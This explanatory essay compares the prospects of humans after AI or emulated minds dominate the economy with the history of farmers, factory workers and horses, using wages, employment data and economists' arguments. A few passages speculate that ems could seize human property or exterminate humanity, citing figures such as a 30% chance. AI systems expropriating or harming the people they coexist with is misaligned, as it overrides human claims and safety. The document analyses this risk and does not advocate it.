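# Could humans keep a viable niche after machines or engineered successors dominate?

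## The claim and where the comparison with farmers comes from

Economists, roboticists and futurists have asked since at least 1960 what place people would keep in an economy where machines do most of the work. One common answer is that people could lose the leading role and still live well, as farmers did. Most people farmed before industry became the main source of output and income. Farming then shrank to a small part of rich economies, but there are still farmers. Humans might likewise keep a niche, meaning a lasting place in the economy or society for a group that does not dominate it. To dominate means to hold most of a society's output, income and decision-making power.

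A successor is any agent that takes over the leading role from present-day humans. Writers on the subject discuss three kinds. AI systems are programs and robots that people design. The most advanced would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means technology able to do all the economically valuable work that people do. Emulated minds, or ems, are software copies of particular human brains. The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in the introduction to *The Age of Em*, describes making one by scanning a brain, recording the features and connections of its cells, and building a computer model that processes signals in the same way. Engineered humans are people whom genetic, medical or mechanical changes have made far more capable than everyone else. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, foresaw people replacing parts of body and brain with better artificial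 ones. He proposed that anyone who went past broad human limits should give up legal standing as a human, accept a severance payment and leave Earth.

### The argument in premises

Writers seldom lay the claim out in full. As an argument it runs like this:

1. Groups that lose dominance often persist.
2. They persist because the groups that overtake them still gain from dealing with them, or respect their claims to property, income or political rights.
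3. Humans would stand in the same position towards their successors.
4. So humans could persist without dominating.

The conclusion is only about what could happen, and a few good historical cases are enough to make a possibility plausible. Anyone who wants a forecast also needs to show that humans would resemble the groups that persisted, and most of the disagreement is about whether they would.

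Hanson's own account gives the historical premise only mixed support. When proto-humans became humans, all but one subspecies went extinct. The move from foraging to farming was gentler, because many of the new farmers were foragers who switched. The gains from industry spread more widely still, across nearby Europe and to a lesser extent the rest of the world, although industry displaced almost all the remaining foragers. Hanson attributes this improvement to laggards becoming better at copying the first movers, and to an economy with more specialised, interdependent kinds of production. He expects ems to break the trend. Most humans would probably gain materially, but the descendants of a tiny fraction of humans would dominate, and ordinary people would have far less influence than before.

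That explanation fits poorly with the claim that humans would be in the position farmers were once in. A farmer's daughter could take a job in a mill, but a person could match an em only by becoming one, because ems can copy themselves with their skills intact and would typically run about a thousand times faster than a human brain.

### Where the comparison comes from

The best-known version is a single sentence in *The Age of Em*. Hanson writes that "foragers and subsistence farmers are marginalized by our industrial world", and that humans will likewise not be the main inhabitants of the em era. He expects them to live far from the em cities, mostly in comfortable retirement on their investments. He uses the comparison to illustrate marginalization and does not offer it as evidence that people will keep their jobs. He also uses the same history as a warning. In an interview with the research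 firm Info-Tech, he notes that farmers replaced foragers and industrialists replaced farmers, and infers that more capable AIs would run the world and leave everyone else at their mercy.

Hanson does not mention factory workers. A search found no earlier text that pairs them with farmers, and the pairing may have grown out of general talk about automation. The closest match is from Moravec, who in 1993 pictured robots running "competitive primary industries, like food production and manufacturing" while almost all humans worked to amuse other humans. He names both sectors, but he compares the robots to slaves and serfs, and the humans who own them to landowners. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson told readers who did not want many copies of themselves to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage", but he did not mention farmers in that passage. ("Upload" was his earlier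 word for an em.)

Farmers appear more often in a different argument, which is about workers moving to other jobs. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Will we ever run out of new jobs* describes people today as technologically unemployed farmers, because the overwhelming majority once worked the land, many inventions cut the labour that farming needed, and workers moved into other sectors without permanent mass unemployment. The people who left farming needed jobs in other sectors, but the niche claim is about those who stayed and needed customers, so it requires different evidence.

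People also disagree about what losing dominance would mean. In October 2016 Hanson debated his fellow economist Bryan Caplan on the resolution that robots will eventually dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages. According to Caplan's account on Econlib (2016), Hanson took "dominate" to mean being the most important part of something, and so accepted that tractors already dominate agriculture. He also denied that Mark Zuckerberg dominates Facebook. Caplan thought this definition far too weak, because the word usually implies power over others. People don't much mind that tractors dominate farming, because farmers decide where the tractors go. If successors also held the decision-making power, humans would depend on their restraint.

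### The economic terms

The dispute turns on a handful of terms from economics, and everyday usage blurs several of them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute advantage | Being able to make more of a good per hour than another producer | A robot picks 100 apples an hour and a person picks 20 |
| Opportunity cost | The value of the best alternative use of a resource | An hour that a surgeon spends typing costs an hour of surgery |
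| Comparative advantage | Giving up less of other goods than another producer does to make a given good | A manager types faster than her secretary but leaves him the typing, because her hour is worth more in management |
| Complements | Inputs that make each other more valuable | A better oven makes a baker's hour worth more |
| Substitutes | Inputs that can replace each other | A ticket machine does the job of a ticket clerk |
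| Labour share | The fraction of national income that pays for work, as opposed to income from capital and land | A country earns $100 and pays $60 of it in wages, a share of 60% |
| Subsistence wage | The lowest wage on which a person can stay alive | Bare food and shelter cost $5 a day, so the subsistence wage is $5 a day |

The example of the manager and secretary comes from *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, by the economist Richard Langlois (2002). He argues that people should divide tasks by who is relatively better at them, so the slower typist still has a job. Harvard Magazine (2016) applied the same reasoning to robots that outperform humans in all work activities, and gave it as the reason economists are sceptical about a jobless future. The principle doesn't determine how much the job pays, which the fourth section discusses.

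The same machine can both complement human labour and substitute for it. In the growth model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines complement human labour when they get better at the jobs they already do, and substitute for it when they take over new ones. At first the complementary effect is larger, and wages rise with computer productivity. Later, substitution can outweigh this effect, and wages fall. On this model, rising wages so far are therefore only weak evidence that wages won't eventually fall.

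How much work humans keep also depends on the kind of successor. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson grants that when machines are very different from humans, each side can plausibly keep many jobs that it does better. Ems are similar enough to humans to be close substitutes, and an em that is much better than humans at one job is probably better at almost all of them. So AI systems with odd gaps in their abilities would leave more room for human work than ems would.

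Wages can also rise while labour's share of national income falls. If the share halves from 60% to 30% while national income triples, total pay rises by half, from $60 to $90 for every $100 of the original income. A falling share does mean that workers receive less of the economy's income relative to owners, which matters more for their influence than for their living standards.

### Keeping a job or living on assets

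People who say that humans will keep a niche may mean that humans will go on doing paid work (the working version), or that they will live on property and transfers without needing to work (the retired version). The two versions depend on different halves of the second premise. The working version requires that successors or their owners gain from trading with humans, and the retired version requires that they respect humans' claims to property and transfers.

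Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, gave an early statement of the working version in a 1960 paper that Langlois quotes. Simon conceded that people had lost their advantage as a source of power and in many repetitive tasks of eye and hand. He thought they kept it in flexible problem-solving, in flexible use of their senses and hands, and in walking over rough ground to wherever they were needed. Langlois defended Simon's forecast on economic grounds, arguing that even if better AI were possible, it would still make sense to build narrow machines and leave judgement in ambiguous situations to people. Companies now sell general-purpose AI systems, which is hard to reconcile with that expectation.

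According to Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019), Simon's 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* also contained the finding that new technology will not lower the wages of all workers, and should raise the average wage if capital becomes cheaper relative to consumer goods. But the average can rise while many people's pay falls, and the result depends on its assumptions. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) give a different reason for hope in *The Race between man and machine*. They argue that employment and the labour share can stay stable in the long run despite rapid automation if the economy keeps creating new, more complex tasks in which people have a comparative advantage.

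A niche for human work might also exist but be too small. Futurism's *Obsolete and Replaced* reports that the technology forecaster Adam Dorr told The Guardian he expects some human occupations to last, including sports coaches, politicians, sex workers and ethicists. But he said there are nowhere near enough of them to employ four billion people.

Hanson's view is much closer to the retired version. In the MIT interview he says that all humans must quickly retire, though collectively they are rich and get richer fast. In his 1994 essay he explains that ems drive down the market value of human labour but raise the total value of all assets, so someone who owns a fair spread of shares and land gains more from those than he loses in wages. But a person whose only asset is the ability to work gets nothing from a rising stock market, even if humans are collectively rich. Hanson saw this and advised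 people to diversify early. He also suggested that politicians tax ems and their copying and give the proceeds to those who would otherwise lose out.

Moravec had noticed that people who still work may need income from the robots, just as retired people would. If robots make all the food and goods while people sell services to each other, money flows to the robot industries and does not come back, because robots don't buy those services. Some people must therefore have a claim on what the robots produce. Moravec looked to share ownership and to taxes on robot companies, which would pay for pensions at ever younger ages until people were retired from birth. His models were Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where oil pays for foreign labour and most citizens live comfortably.

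Caplan objects that such people are not marginal. In a review of *The Age of Em* on Econlib, he asks the reader to imagine that foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing. Nobody would call them marginalised, even if few of them ran companies. He is right that farmers are a poor comparison for the retired version. A farmer lives by selling what he grows, so a pensioner or an absentee landlord would be a closer match.

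The harder question is whether the human owners would keep their property. In a passage that Caplan quotes, Hanson hopes that ems would leave human property alone for the same reasons that people today do not rob retirees: theft on that scale would threaten institutions everyone relies on, and the two groups have social ties. Caplan answers that millennia of em experience would fit into one human year. If each em generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth, the chance in a single human year would be around 40%. That figure assumes that about a hundred generations pass in that year and that each faces the risk independently. It would be much lower if the danger lay mostly in how people set up the institutions at the start.

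### Four tests of viability

Whether a niche is viable depends on what one asks of it, and there are four things to ask.

Survival means the group's members stay alive and can raise children. A living wage means their work pays enough for a decent life, well above subsistence. A valued role means other people want what they do and respect them for it. Influence means they can affect the decisions that shape their future, through votes, ownership or the power to withhold something others need.

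Present-day farmers can pass some of these tests while failing others. The owner of a large grain farm in a rich country may well pass all four, with a good income, public regard and a lobby that governments listen to, although farmers no longer set the direction of the economy. Her neighbour on a small farm may lose money every year and get by on a subsidy and a spouse's salary. That family survives and the village may prize the farm, but the farm work fails the wage test. A subsistence farmer in a poor country feeds a family in most years, earns almost no money, and has little say over the trade rules, land laws and roads that determine whether the farm will last. All three count as evidence that farmers persisted.

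After a transition, humans could pass and fail these tests in stranger combinations. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives, as a guess, a roughly one in three chance that human wages will crash below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within 100, but notes that people could still have a high quality of life. They would fail the wage test but, with some other income, pass the survival test. Moravec's retired citizens would also keep influence through their vote, which he called one of the very few advantages left to humans. Even retired humans might not survive. Caplan reported that Hanson put a 30% chance on ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation, and Hanson replied under the post that he had meant at most 30%.

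The main objection to the comparison is that farmers lost their absolute advantage in only one sector. Those who left could find work in other sectors, and those who stayed could sell to people working there. Humans might lose their absolute advantage in every sector. They would then have no other sector to move to, and every buyer could get the same work more cheaply from a machine.

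## What happened to farmers and factory workers

Farming employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 1.9% in 2000, according to *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*, a US Department of Agriculture history (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005).

| Year | Farming's share of the workforce | Farming's share of GDP | Work or income off the farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 41% | no figure | no figure |
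| 1930 | 21.5% | 7.7% | 30% of farmers |
| 1945 | 16% | 6.8% | 27% of farmers |
| 1970 | 4% | 2.3% | 54% of farm households |
| 2000–02 | 1.9% | 0.7% | 93% of farm households |

Starting in 1970, the last column shows households with any off-farm income rather than farmers who worked elsewhere. Over the same century, the number of farms fell by 63% while the area farmed barely changed, so the average farm grew to about 2.7 times its old size.

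The number of farm workers fell, as did their share of the workforce. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Farm Labor* counts 7.60 million self-employed and family workers on farms in 1950 and 2.06 million in 2000. Hired workers fell from 2.33 million to 1.13 million over the same period. Employment levelled off around 1990, and on a different count the number of hired jobs has since grown by 10%, from 1.07 million in 2010 to 1.18 million in 2024. Farm output grew by 187% between 1948 and 2017 while hours of farm work fell by 83%, according to *Farm Labor, Human Capital, and Agricultural Productivity in the United States*, by Wang, Hoppe and colleagues, so an hour's work yielded about 17 times as much in 2017 as in 1948.

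Much of the world is at an earlier stage of the same shift. The International Labour Organization estimates that farming's share of world employment fell from about 40% in 2000 to a little over a quarter in the early 2020s, and close to 900 million people still work in farming.

American manufacturing shrank later. Leaving aside the Second World War, its share of nonfarm jobs peaked at 32% in May 1953, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but the number of jobs kept growing until June 1979, when it reached 19.6 million. There were still 17.3 million in January 2000, but a third of them disappeared in the next ten years, leaving 11.5 million in February 2010. The bureau's *All Employees, Manufacturing* shows 12.65 million in September 2026, and Nevada Workforce's *US Economic Summary* shows manufacturing at 8.0% of nonfarm employment in July 2026.

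While factory employment fell, the Federal Reserve's index of manufacturing production roughly doubled between 1979 and 2019. The economist Susan Houseman has shown that much of this growth came from computers and electronics, where statisticians count a faster chip as more output, so output at most other factories grew far less than the index did.

### Why farms and factories needed fewer workers

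The number of workers an industry needs equals the number of customers it has, times how much each customer buys, divided by how much each worker produces.

Suppose that over a century each farm worker's output grows tenfold, each person consumes 1.5 times as much farm produce, and the population doubles. Total demand triples (1.5 × 2), so farms need only 3/10 as many workers as before. If 40 of 100 workers farmed at the start, farms now need 12. The workforce has also doubled, to 200, so farming's share of it falls from 40% to 6%.

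When farmers buy tractors, they grow more with less work, and food gets cheaper. People can only eat so much, so they buy a little more food and spend most of what they save on other things, such as cars, haircuts and schooling. Farm prices fall by more than farm sales rise, so the industry no longer takes in enough money to support everyone in it. Some farmers give up, or their children take other jobs. Meanwhile, the industries that households now spend more on hire workers.

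The American figures follow this pattern. Between 1948 and 2017, farm output grew to 2.87 times its 1948 level and the population to about 2.2 times. Output per hour of work rose 17-fold, but output per head of population rose by only 30%, and some of that increase was exported. Wang and colleagues found that the total quantity of inputs hardly changed, because farmers replaced labour with equipment, chemicals and bought-in services. For example, the number of tractors on American farms rose from 920,000 in 1930 to 4.7 million in 1960, according to Dimitri and colleagues.

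An industry can become more productive and still employ more people. If prices fall by 10% and customers buy 20% more as a result, the industry will probably need more workers. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) found that American employment in textiles, steel and cars grew for decades while productivity in those industries rose quickly. Employment fell only later, when most people already had the goods and further price cuts attracted few new buyers. This is how manufacturing could take in people leaving farming and then, a few decades later, start losing workers itself.

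### Why the farmers who stayed could prosper

Farm households in the United States are now better off than average. Their median income in 2024 was $102,748, compared with $83,730 for all US households (USDA Economic Research Service, *Farm Household Well-being*, 2026). The gap in wealth is much larger. *America's Farms and Ranches at a Glance* (Lacy, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 2% of farm households had less wealth than the median US household. In the 1930s farm incomes were low even by the standards of the Depression, so by these figures farmers lost their dominance but ended up richer than the typical US household.

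But most of the income does not come from farming. The median farm household lost $1,830 on farming in 2024, and 86% of households got more than half their income from other sources, such as jobs, pensions and investments. Many farm families caught up with other households' incomes by taking jobs off the farm. Dimitri and colleagues say this work played a key role in raising farm household income over the twentieth century.

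USDA's definition of a farm explains some of this. It includes any place that sells at least $1,000 of farm products in a year, or normally would, so a country house with a few cattle can qualify. Lacy and colleagues separate these places from farms that are serious businesses. They sort family farms by yearly revenue and, for those under $350,000, by the main occupation of the person in charge.

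| Type of family farm | Share of all farms | Share of output | Average income from farming | Average off-farm income | Median household income | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small: operator retired | 11.6% | 1.1% | $8,900 | $87,700 | $70,800 | $1.5m |
| Small: operator has another main occupation | 39.0% | 4.4% | −$9,300 | $177,000 | $133,700 | $1.4m |
| Small: farming is main occupation, revenue under $150,000 | 30.9% | 4.1% | −$4,200 | $89,600 | $67,400 | $1.5m |
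| Small: farming is main occupation, revenue $150,000 to $349,999 | 4.9% | 7.6% | $43,700 | $84,900 | $115,600 | $2.6m |
| Midsize: revenue $350,000 to $999,999 | 6.1% | 18.4% | $123,000 | $111,200 | $206,700 | $3.4m |
| Large: revenue $1m to $4,999,999 | 4.2% | 30.4% | $361,300 | $118,000 | $396,700 | $4.8m |
| Very large: revenue $5m or more | 0.5% | 19.8% | $2,046,400 | $341,000 | $1,247,600 | $9.3m |

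(Farms without a majority family owner make up the rest.)

The roughly 200,000 farms in the bottom three rows pay their owners well. They make up 11% of all farms and account for 69% of output. The farmers in the third row, almost a third of the total, call farming their main occupation but on average lose money at it. Nearly two thirds of their households have incomes below the US median. They have kept their occupation and often a valuable piece of land, but farming does not earn them a living wage.

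The wealth figures overstate how well farmers have done, for two reasons. The survey no longer includes families who went bankrupt or sold up, and farmers are business owners, who tend to be richer than employees in any trade. USDA Economic Research Service's *Assessing Farm Household Well-Being* gives older figures that allow a fairer comparison, in which farmers are still ahead but by a smaller margin: median net worth was $457,000 for farm households, $231,000 for other self-employed households and $90,000 for the remaining nonfarm households.

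The farmers who prospered from farming ran the machines and owned the land. A tractor multiplied what its driver could do in a day, and a driver who owned the crop kept the proceeds. Economists call land a fixed factor, meaning an input to production whose supply, unlike that of tractors, cannot easily be increased. A growing population increases demand for land, both for food and for houses. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, most of what farm households own is farm property, and most of that property's value is farmland. Federal subsidies have also supported farm incomes since 1933.

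Hired workers did the same kind of work on the same farms but did not own them. In 2024, nonsupervisory farmworkers earned an average of $18.12 an hour, about 60% of the $30.13 earned by nonsupervisory workers outside farming. About 42% of hired crop workers in 2020–22 had no legal authorisation to work in the United States, which leaves them with very little influence over their conditions. An earlier USDA Economic Research Service page lists hired farmworkers among the most economically disadvantaged groups in the country.

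Their pay has nevertheless risen by half since 1990, after inflation. It has grown by 1.9% a year over the past ten years, which fits growers' reports that workers have become harder to find. A grower hiring fruit pickers has to offer enough to compete with a warehouse or a building site, so the wage in a shrunken industry depends heavily on what other industries will pay for the same person.

Sharecroppers and other tenants, who farmed other people's land, often lost their place in farming altogether. The farm census counted about 926,000 Black farm operators in 1920, most of them tenants in the South, and fewer than 50,000 Black producers in 2022. Mechanical cotton harvesting, routine by the late 1960s, contributed to the decline, as did discrimination by lenders and officials. Many families also left for better-paid work in northern cities.

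Factory workers who kept their jobs were like hired hands on a farm, because shareholders owned the machines. For decades, these workers earned more than similar workers outside manufacturing. Federal Reserve economist Kimberly Bayard and colleagues (2022) found in *Are Manufacturing Jobs Still Good Jobs?* that this extra pay had disappeared, and they linked much of the loss to the decline of unions.

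### What happened to the people who lost their jobs

Economists know more about displaced factory workers than about the families who left farming, because modern payroll and tax records let researchers follow people and places for years. The main difficulty is working out what would have happened otherwise, since a town whose factories install robots may have been in trouble already or may be doing unusually well.

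Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo addressed this problem in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They compared 722 American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They estimated each market's exposure to robots from the industries it already had and how quickly those industries adopted robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States. An area full of car plants therefore counted as highly exposed whether or not its own firms adopted robots. Before 1990, the most exposed areas had followed similar trends to the others, which makes it more likely that robots caused the later difference.

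The estimates shrank as the work progressed. In an early abstract, which the blog Slate Star Codex quotes, each robot eliminated about seven jobs, and one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 1.2 to 1.6%. The published version estimates that each robot eliminated about 3.3 jobs nationally, and that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.42%. The loss within an exposed area is larger, about six jobs per robot, because buyers elsewhere share the benefit of cheaper goods. American firms added roughly one robot per thousand workers over the period, so the total came to a few hundred thousand jobs, which is small for a workforce of about 150 million.

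*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth et al., 2021) applied a similar method to Germany between 1994 and 2014. Robots reduced manufacturing employment there too, but new service jobs made up for the loss. Many workers already in exposed plants stayed with their employer and moved to other tasks. The adjustment fell mainly on young people, who found fewer factory jobs open to them. The effect of robots on workers evidently depends a good deal on how firms, unions and training systems respond.

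Imports from China did far more damage in the United States than robots did. In both cases, someone or something else began doing the displaced workers' jobs for less money. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) again compared 722 local labour markets, from 1990 to 2007. It measured each area's exposure by the industries the area had at the start and the growth of Chinese imports in those industries. To separate the growth caused by China's rising capacity from changes in American demand, it used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries. An extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade cut the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by about 0.6 percentage points. The paper estimates that Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment over the period. More people in the exposed areas also drew disability and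 other benefits.

Later work has questioned the size of this effect more than its existence. When Kirill Borusyak, Peter Hull and Xavier Jaravel compared areas with equally large manufacturing sectors in each decade, in *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (2022), the estimate fell by about half. Autor, Dorn and Hanson's follow-up, *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), found that the harm to exposed areas lasted until at least 2019, although the growth in imports had levelled off around 2010.

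In *Places versus People* (2025), the same three economists and two colleagues followed individual workers as well as areas. Total employment in the exposed places recovered after 2010, mostly because people who had not worked in the factories, including young adults and immigrants, took jobs in services. Few of the original factory workers made that move, which shows that a town's total employment can recover even if the people who lost their jobs do not.

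Research on mass layoffs also finds that the losses last. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, used Pennsylvania records from the 1970s and 1980s to follow people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs after at least six years with the same employer. Five or six years later, they were earning about 25% less than similar workers who had kept their jobs. These losses were unusually large because Pennsylvania's heavy industry was collapsing at the time. When Kenneth Couch and Dana Placzek (2010) repeated the study in Connecticut, the loss after six years was at most 15%.

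Workers lose much more from a layoff when the wider economy is weak. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, added up the earnings that men lost over the twenty years after a mass layoff. The total was 1.4 years of their previous pay if the national unemployment rate was below 6% when they lost their jobs, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

### How far the comparison carries over

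Nearly all the good outcomes in this record depended on other sectors that still needed people. Former farmers found work there, farm households took second jobs there, and growers had to pay hired workers more to compete with those sectors for labor. When factory work shrank in turn, services expanded. Goods-producing industries employed 39% of American nonfarm workers in 1946 and 14% in 2009, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and their share has hardly changed since.

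If machines did every job more cheaply than people, all three groups would lose this support at once. Davis and von Wachter found a mild version of this problem, since the same layoff cost workers twice as much when other employers were not hiring.

Farm employment also fell slowly. If people work for about forty years, retirement alone removes around 2.5% of a workforce each year. The number of self-employed and family workers on American farms fell by an average of 2.6% a year between 1950 and 2000. Farming could have shrunk at almost that rate without anyone leaving in mid-career, as long as few young people joined. In practice the decline was uneven, and many farmers did leave in mid-career in the 1950s and 1960s, but during a long boom. Manufacturing jobs disappeared at about 4% a year between 2000 and 2010, too fast for retirement to absorb, and the decade ended in a deep recession.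 The contrast suggests that a slow transition would hurt far fewer people than a fast one, even if the end result were the same.

Optimists reply that people in 1900 could not have named the jobs their grandchildren would do. *New Frontiers* (Autor et al., 2024) compared job titles in census records and found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were in kinds of work that did not exist in 1940. On this view, the fact that nobody can say what work people would do after AGI is only weak evidence that they would have none.

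The reply works well against anyone who argues from a list of existing jobs. It works less well against the argument from AGI, because it doesn't explain why the new jobs went to people. People got them because no machine could learn them. A tractor could do only the work it was built for, while a farmer could learn a new trade, so each new kind of work started out as human work and often stayed that way for decades. A machine that learned new tasks as quickly and cheaply as a person would compete for the new jobs from the start. Past experience cannot show whether people would still get some of them, because no earlier machine had that ability.

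Farm machines also needed people more directly. The tractor replaced the horse but still needed a driver, and a farmer who could work ten times as much land was worth more per hour. If the tractor drives itself and decides what to plant, the farmer's skill loses its market value. His land keeps its value as long as the law protects his title, and he can live on the rent. The hired picker has no rent to live on, and someone who owns little and works for a wage is much more like the picker than the landowner.

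## What happened to horses, handloom weavers and foragers

Tractors made farmers more productive but put horses out of work. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, count 26.7 million horses and mules on American farms at the peak in 1918 and fewer than 3 million in 1960. The number of horses off the farm fell even faster, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than 2 million in 1924, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark (quoted in Transport Geography's *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*).

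Before that, horses had benefited from industrialisation. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, and anyone judging from the record in 1900 would have thought horses were safe. The essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains why earlier inventions did not hurt them. A horse towing a barge could move 50 times as much as a horse pulling a cart, which made transport cheaper, so people shipped far more goods. Railways displaced the coaches that competed with them directly, and the number running daily between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one in 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

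Tractors took decades to replace horses and mules on American farms. Early tractors could plough but could not weed between rows of growing crops. The Farmall, introduced in 1924, could do that weeding, and rubber tyres made tractors better at hauling in the 1930s. In 1940, 53% of American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, and fewer than 5% had a tractor and no animals. By 1956 the remaining animals did very little work. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that about a third of farms worked a horse or mule on at least one day that year, and two thirds of those farms did so on fewer than ten days.

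### Why cheap horses still lost their jobs

Clark points out that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but "that wage was so low that it did not pay for their feed".

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives an example of how a horse can have a comparative advantage over a tractor and still not be worth keeping. In a day, the horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while the tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but the horse's comparative advantage is in ploughing. If the horse ploughs an acre, the tractor has a fifth of a day free to haul another 10 ton-miles, twice what the horse could haul itself. If hauling pays 5 cents a ton-mile, the horse brings in 50 cents a day. If it costs 60 cents a day to keep, the owner is better off without it.

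The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. This made horses cheaper to keep and slowed the switch to tractors. But a horse also needed shelter, a vet and several hours of a farmer's time each week. Olmstead and Rhode cite an official estimate that by 1944 tractors were saving American farmers 760 million hours a year in looking after animals. A mature farm horse also ate the produce of about three acres of cropland. Horses and mules ate the crops from 93 million acres in 1915 and from 5 million in 1960, and farmers used the freed land to grow food and fibre for people.

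Slaughter accounts for only part of the fall in horse numbers. By Csorba's figures, 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940 went to inspected slaughterhouses. The average for 1948 to 1958 was about 40%, and most of the meat went to dogs and cats. Owners also controlled breeding, and they bred few foals when there was no work for them. People decide for themselves whether to have children, so a fall in the demand for human labour would not shrink the human population in the same way.

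Horses now have a sizeable niche in leisure. The American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* puts the number in the United States at 6.65 million in 2023, with racing, recreation and competition each supporting nearly half a million jobs for people. The total was 7.2 million in 2017, according to American Horse Publications' *Results from the 2023 National Equine Economic Impact Study Released*. The country had roughly one horse or mule for every four people in 1918 and now has about one horse for every fifty. Britain had more than three million horses in late Victorian times and now has well under a million, nearly all for leisure and sport, according to Austen's *Changes through the ages* (Horse & Hound, 2024). A few horses still do farm work. Many Amish farmers, for example, plough with them because their church forbids tractors in the field.

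### Leontief's comparison with human workers

The economist Wassily Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, used horses to show that rising output per worker does not prove that workers are secure. If tractors replace horses while the harvest stays the same, the harvest per horse rises every year until no horses are left.

Leontief developed the comparison between workers and horses in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. Steam power had taken over physical work and made people more valuable for directing the machines. Computers were now taking over mental work, and he expected that they could in principle replace anyone who works by following specific instructions. He saw no reason why displaced workers must find jobs in other industries,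 since displaced horses had not. Lower wages could delay the process, just as smaller rations of oats could have kept horses competitive for a while, but wages cannot keep falling along with the price of machines because workers still have to meet their needs.

Leontief thought people could avoid the horses' fate because people can vote. He joked that if horses could have joined a political party, Congress could have put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged it to the defence budget. He recommended shorter working hours for people, with public transfers to make up the lost income.

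His worries about unemployment proved premature. In 1982 he thought unemployment was rising from one business cycle to the next, and the American rate was above 10% that autumn. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) notes that the rate has since dropped to 5.5% or less several times. This counts against his timing more than his argument, since horses also stayed in use through a century of new machines before they were replaced.

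In their 2015 reply, *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, the economists Brynjolfsson and McAfee list several things that set people apart from horses. People want some services from other people, such as coaching, theatre and hospitality. They can also own capital, vote and, if all else fails, revolt. Only the demand for human contact would keep people in work. The rest would help them get an income without working, though the economists concede that ownership is very unequal, with the richest 1% holding 48% of the world's wealth in 2014.

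### Tabarrok's case that humans will keep working

Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, makes the fullest case that human work itself will stay valuable. His argument starts with perfect substitutes, two kinds of worker where one can replace the other at the same rate in every task. To be a perfect substitute for people, an AI that does the work of ten software engineers would also have to do the work of ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. He thinks engines came close to being perfect substitutes for horses because they were about 100 times better at everything, whereas AI is far better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others.

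Tabarrok argues that people and AIs are unlikely to be perfect substitutes, because even people with and without degrees are not. Economists measure substitution by how far employers change their mix of workers when relative wages change. If graduates' wages rise by 1% relative to those of other workers, employers cut the ratio of graduates to others by just under 2%. With perfect substitutes, they would switch completely. If people and AIs are also imperfect substitutes, more AI workers would allow each person to produce more, because people could free the AIs for what they do best. Tabarrok accepts that wages might still fall if the goods people make became cheaper faster than people became more productive.

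The history of the tractor weakens this argument. For decades tractors were much better than horses at ploughing but worse at cultivating and hauling, which is why many farms kept both. As tractors improved, they replaced horses anyway. The tractor in the ploughing example above also has uneven abilities, since it is five times better than the horse at one task and ten times better at the other. Uneven abilities kept horses in work for longer, but they did not raise the value of a horse's work above the cost of keeping it.

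Tabarrok also argues that people can use new technology, while a horse cannot drive a tractor. He points out that wages have risen for generations even though the number of workers has grown enormously and a worker's closest substitute is another human. Capital and technology grew faster than the workforce. This is a stronger argument, because people can learn to work with almost any machine. But horses also benefited from new equipment, such as canals and better ploughs, as long as it required horses, and AI systems may not require people.

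His last argument is that the money saved by mechanised farming and transport went on things horses could not provide, whereas people own the AI systems, so they will receive the income and can spend it on things that other people make. He expects much of it to go to whatever is hardest to automate, just as people who save time with a search engine spend their money on restaurants and healthcare. Owning the machines gives people a choice that horses never had, but it guarantees customers for human workers only if the owners prefer human work or find it cheaper.

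Tabarrok says his conclusion could fail if AI stopped getting smarter while robots improved greatly. The robots could then replace many workers without producing the rapid growth that would raise demand for the rest. His conclusion could also fail if people spent most of their income on something only AI could supply, such as status goods in a virtual world.

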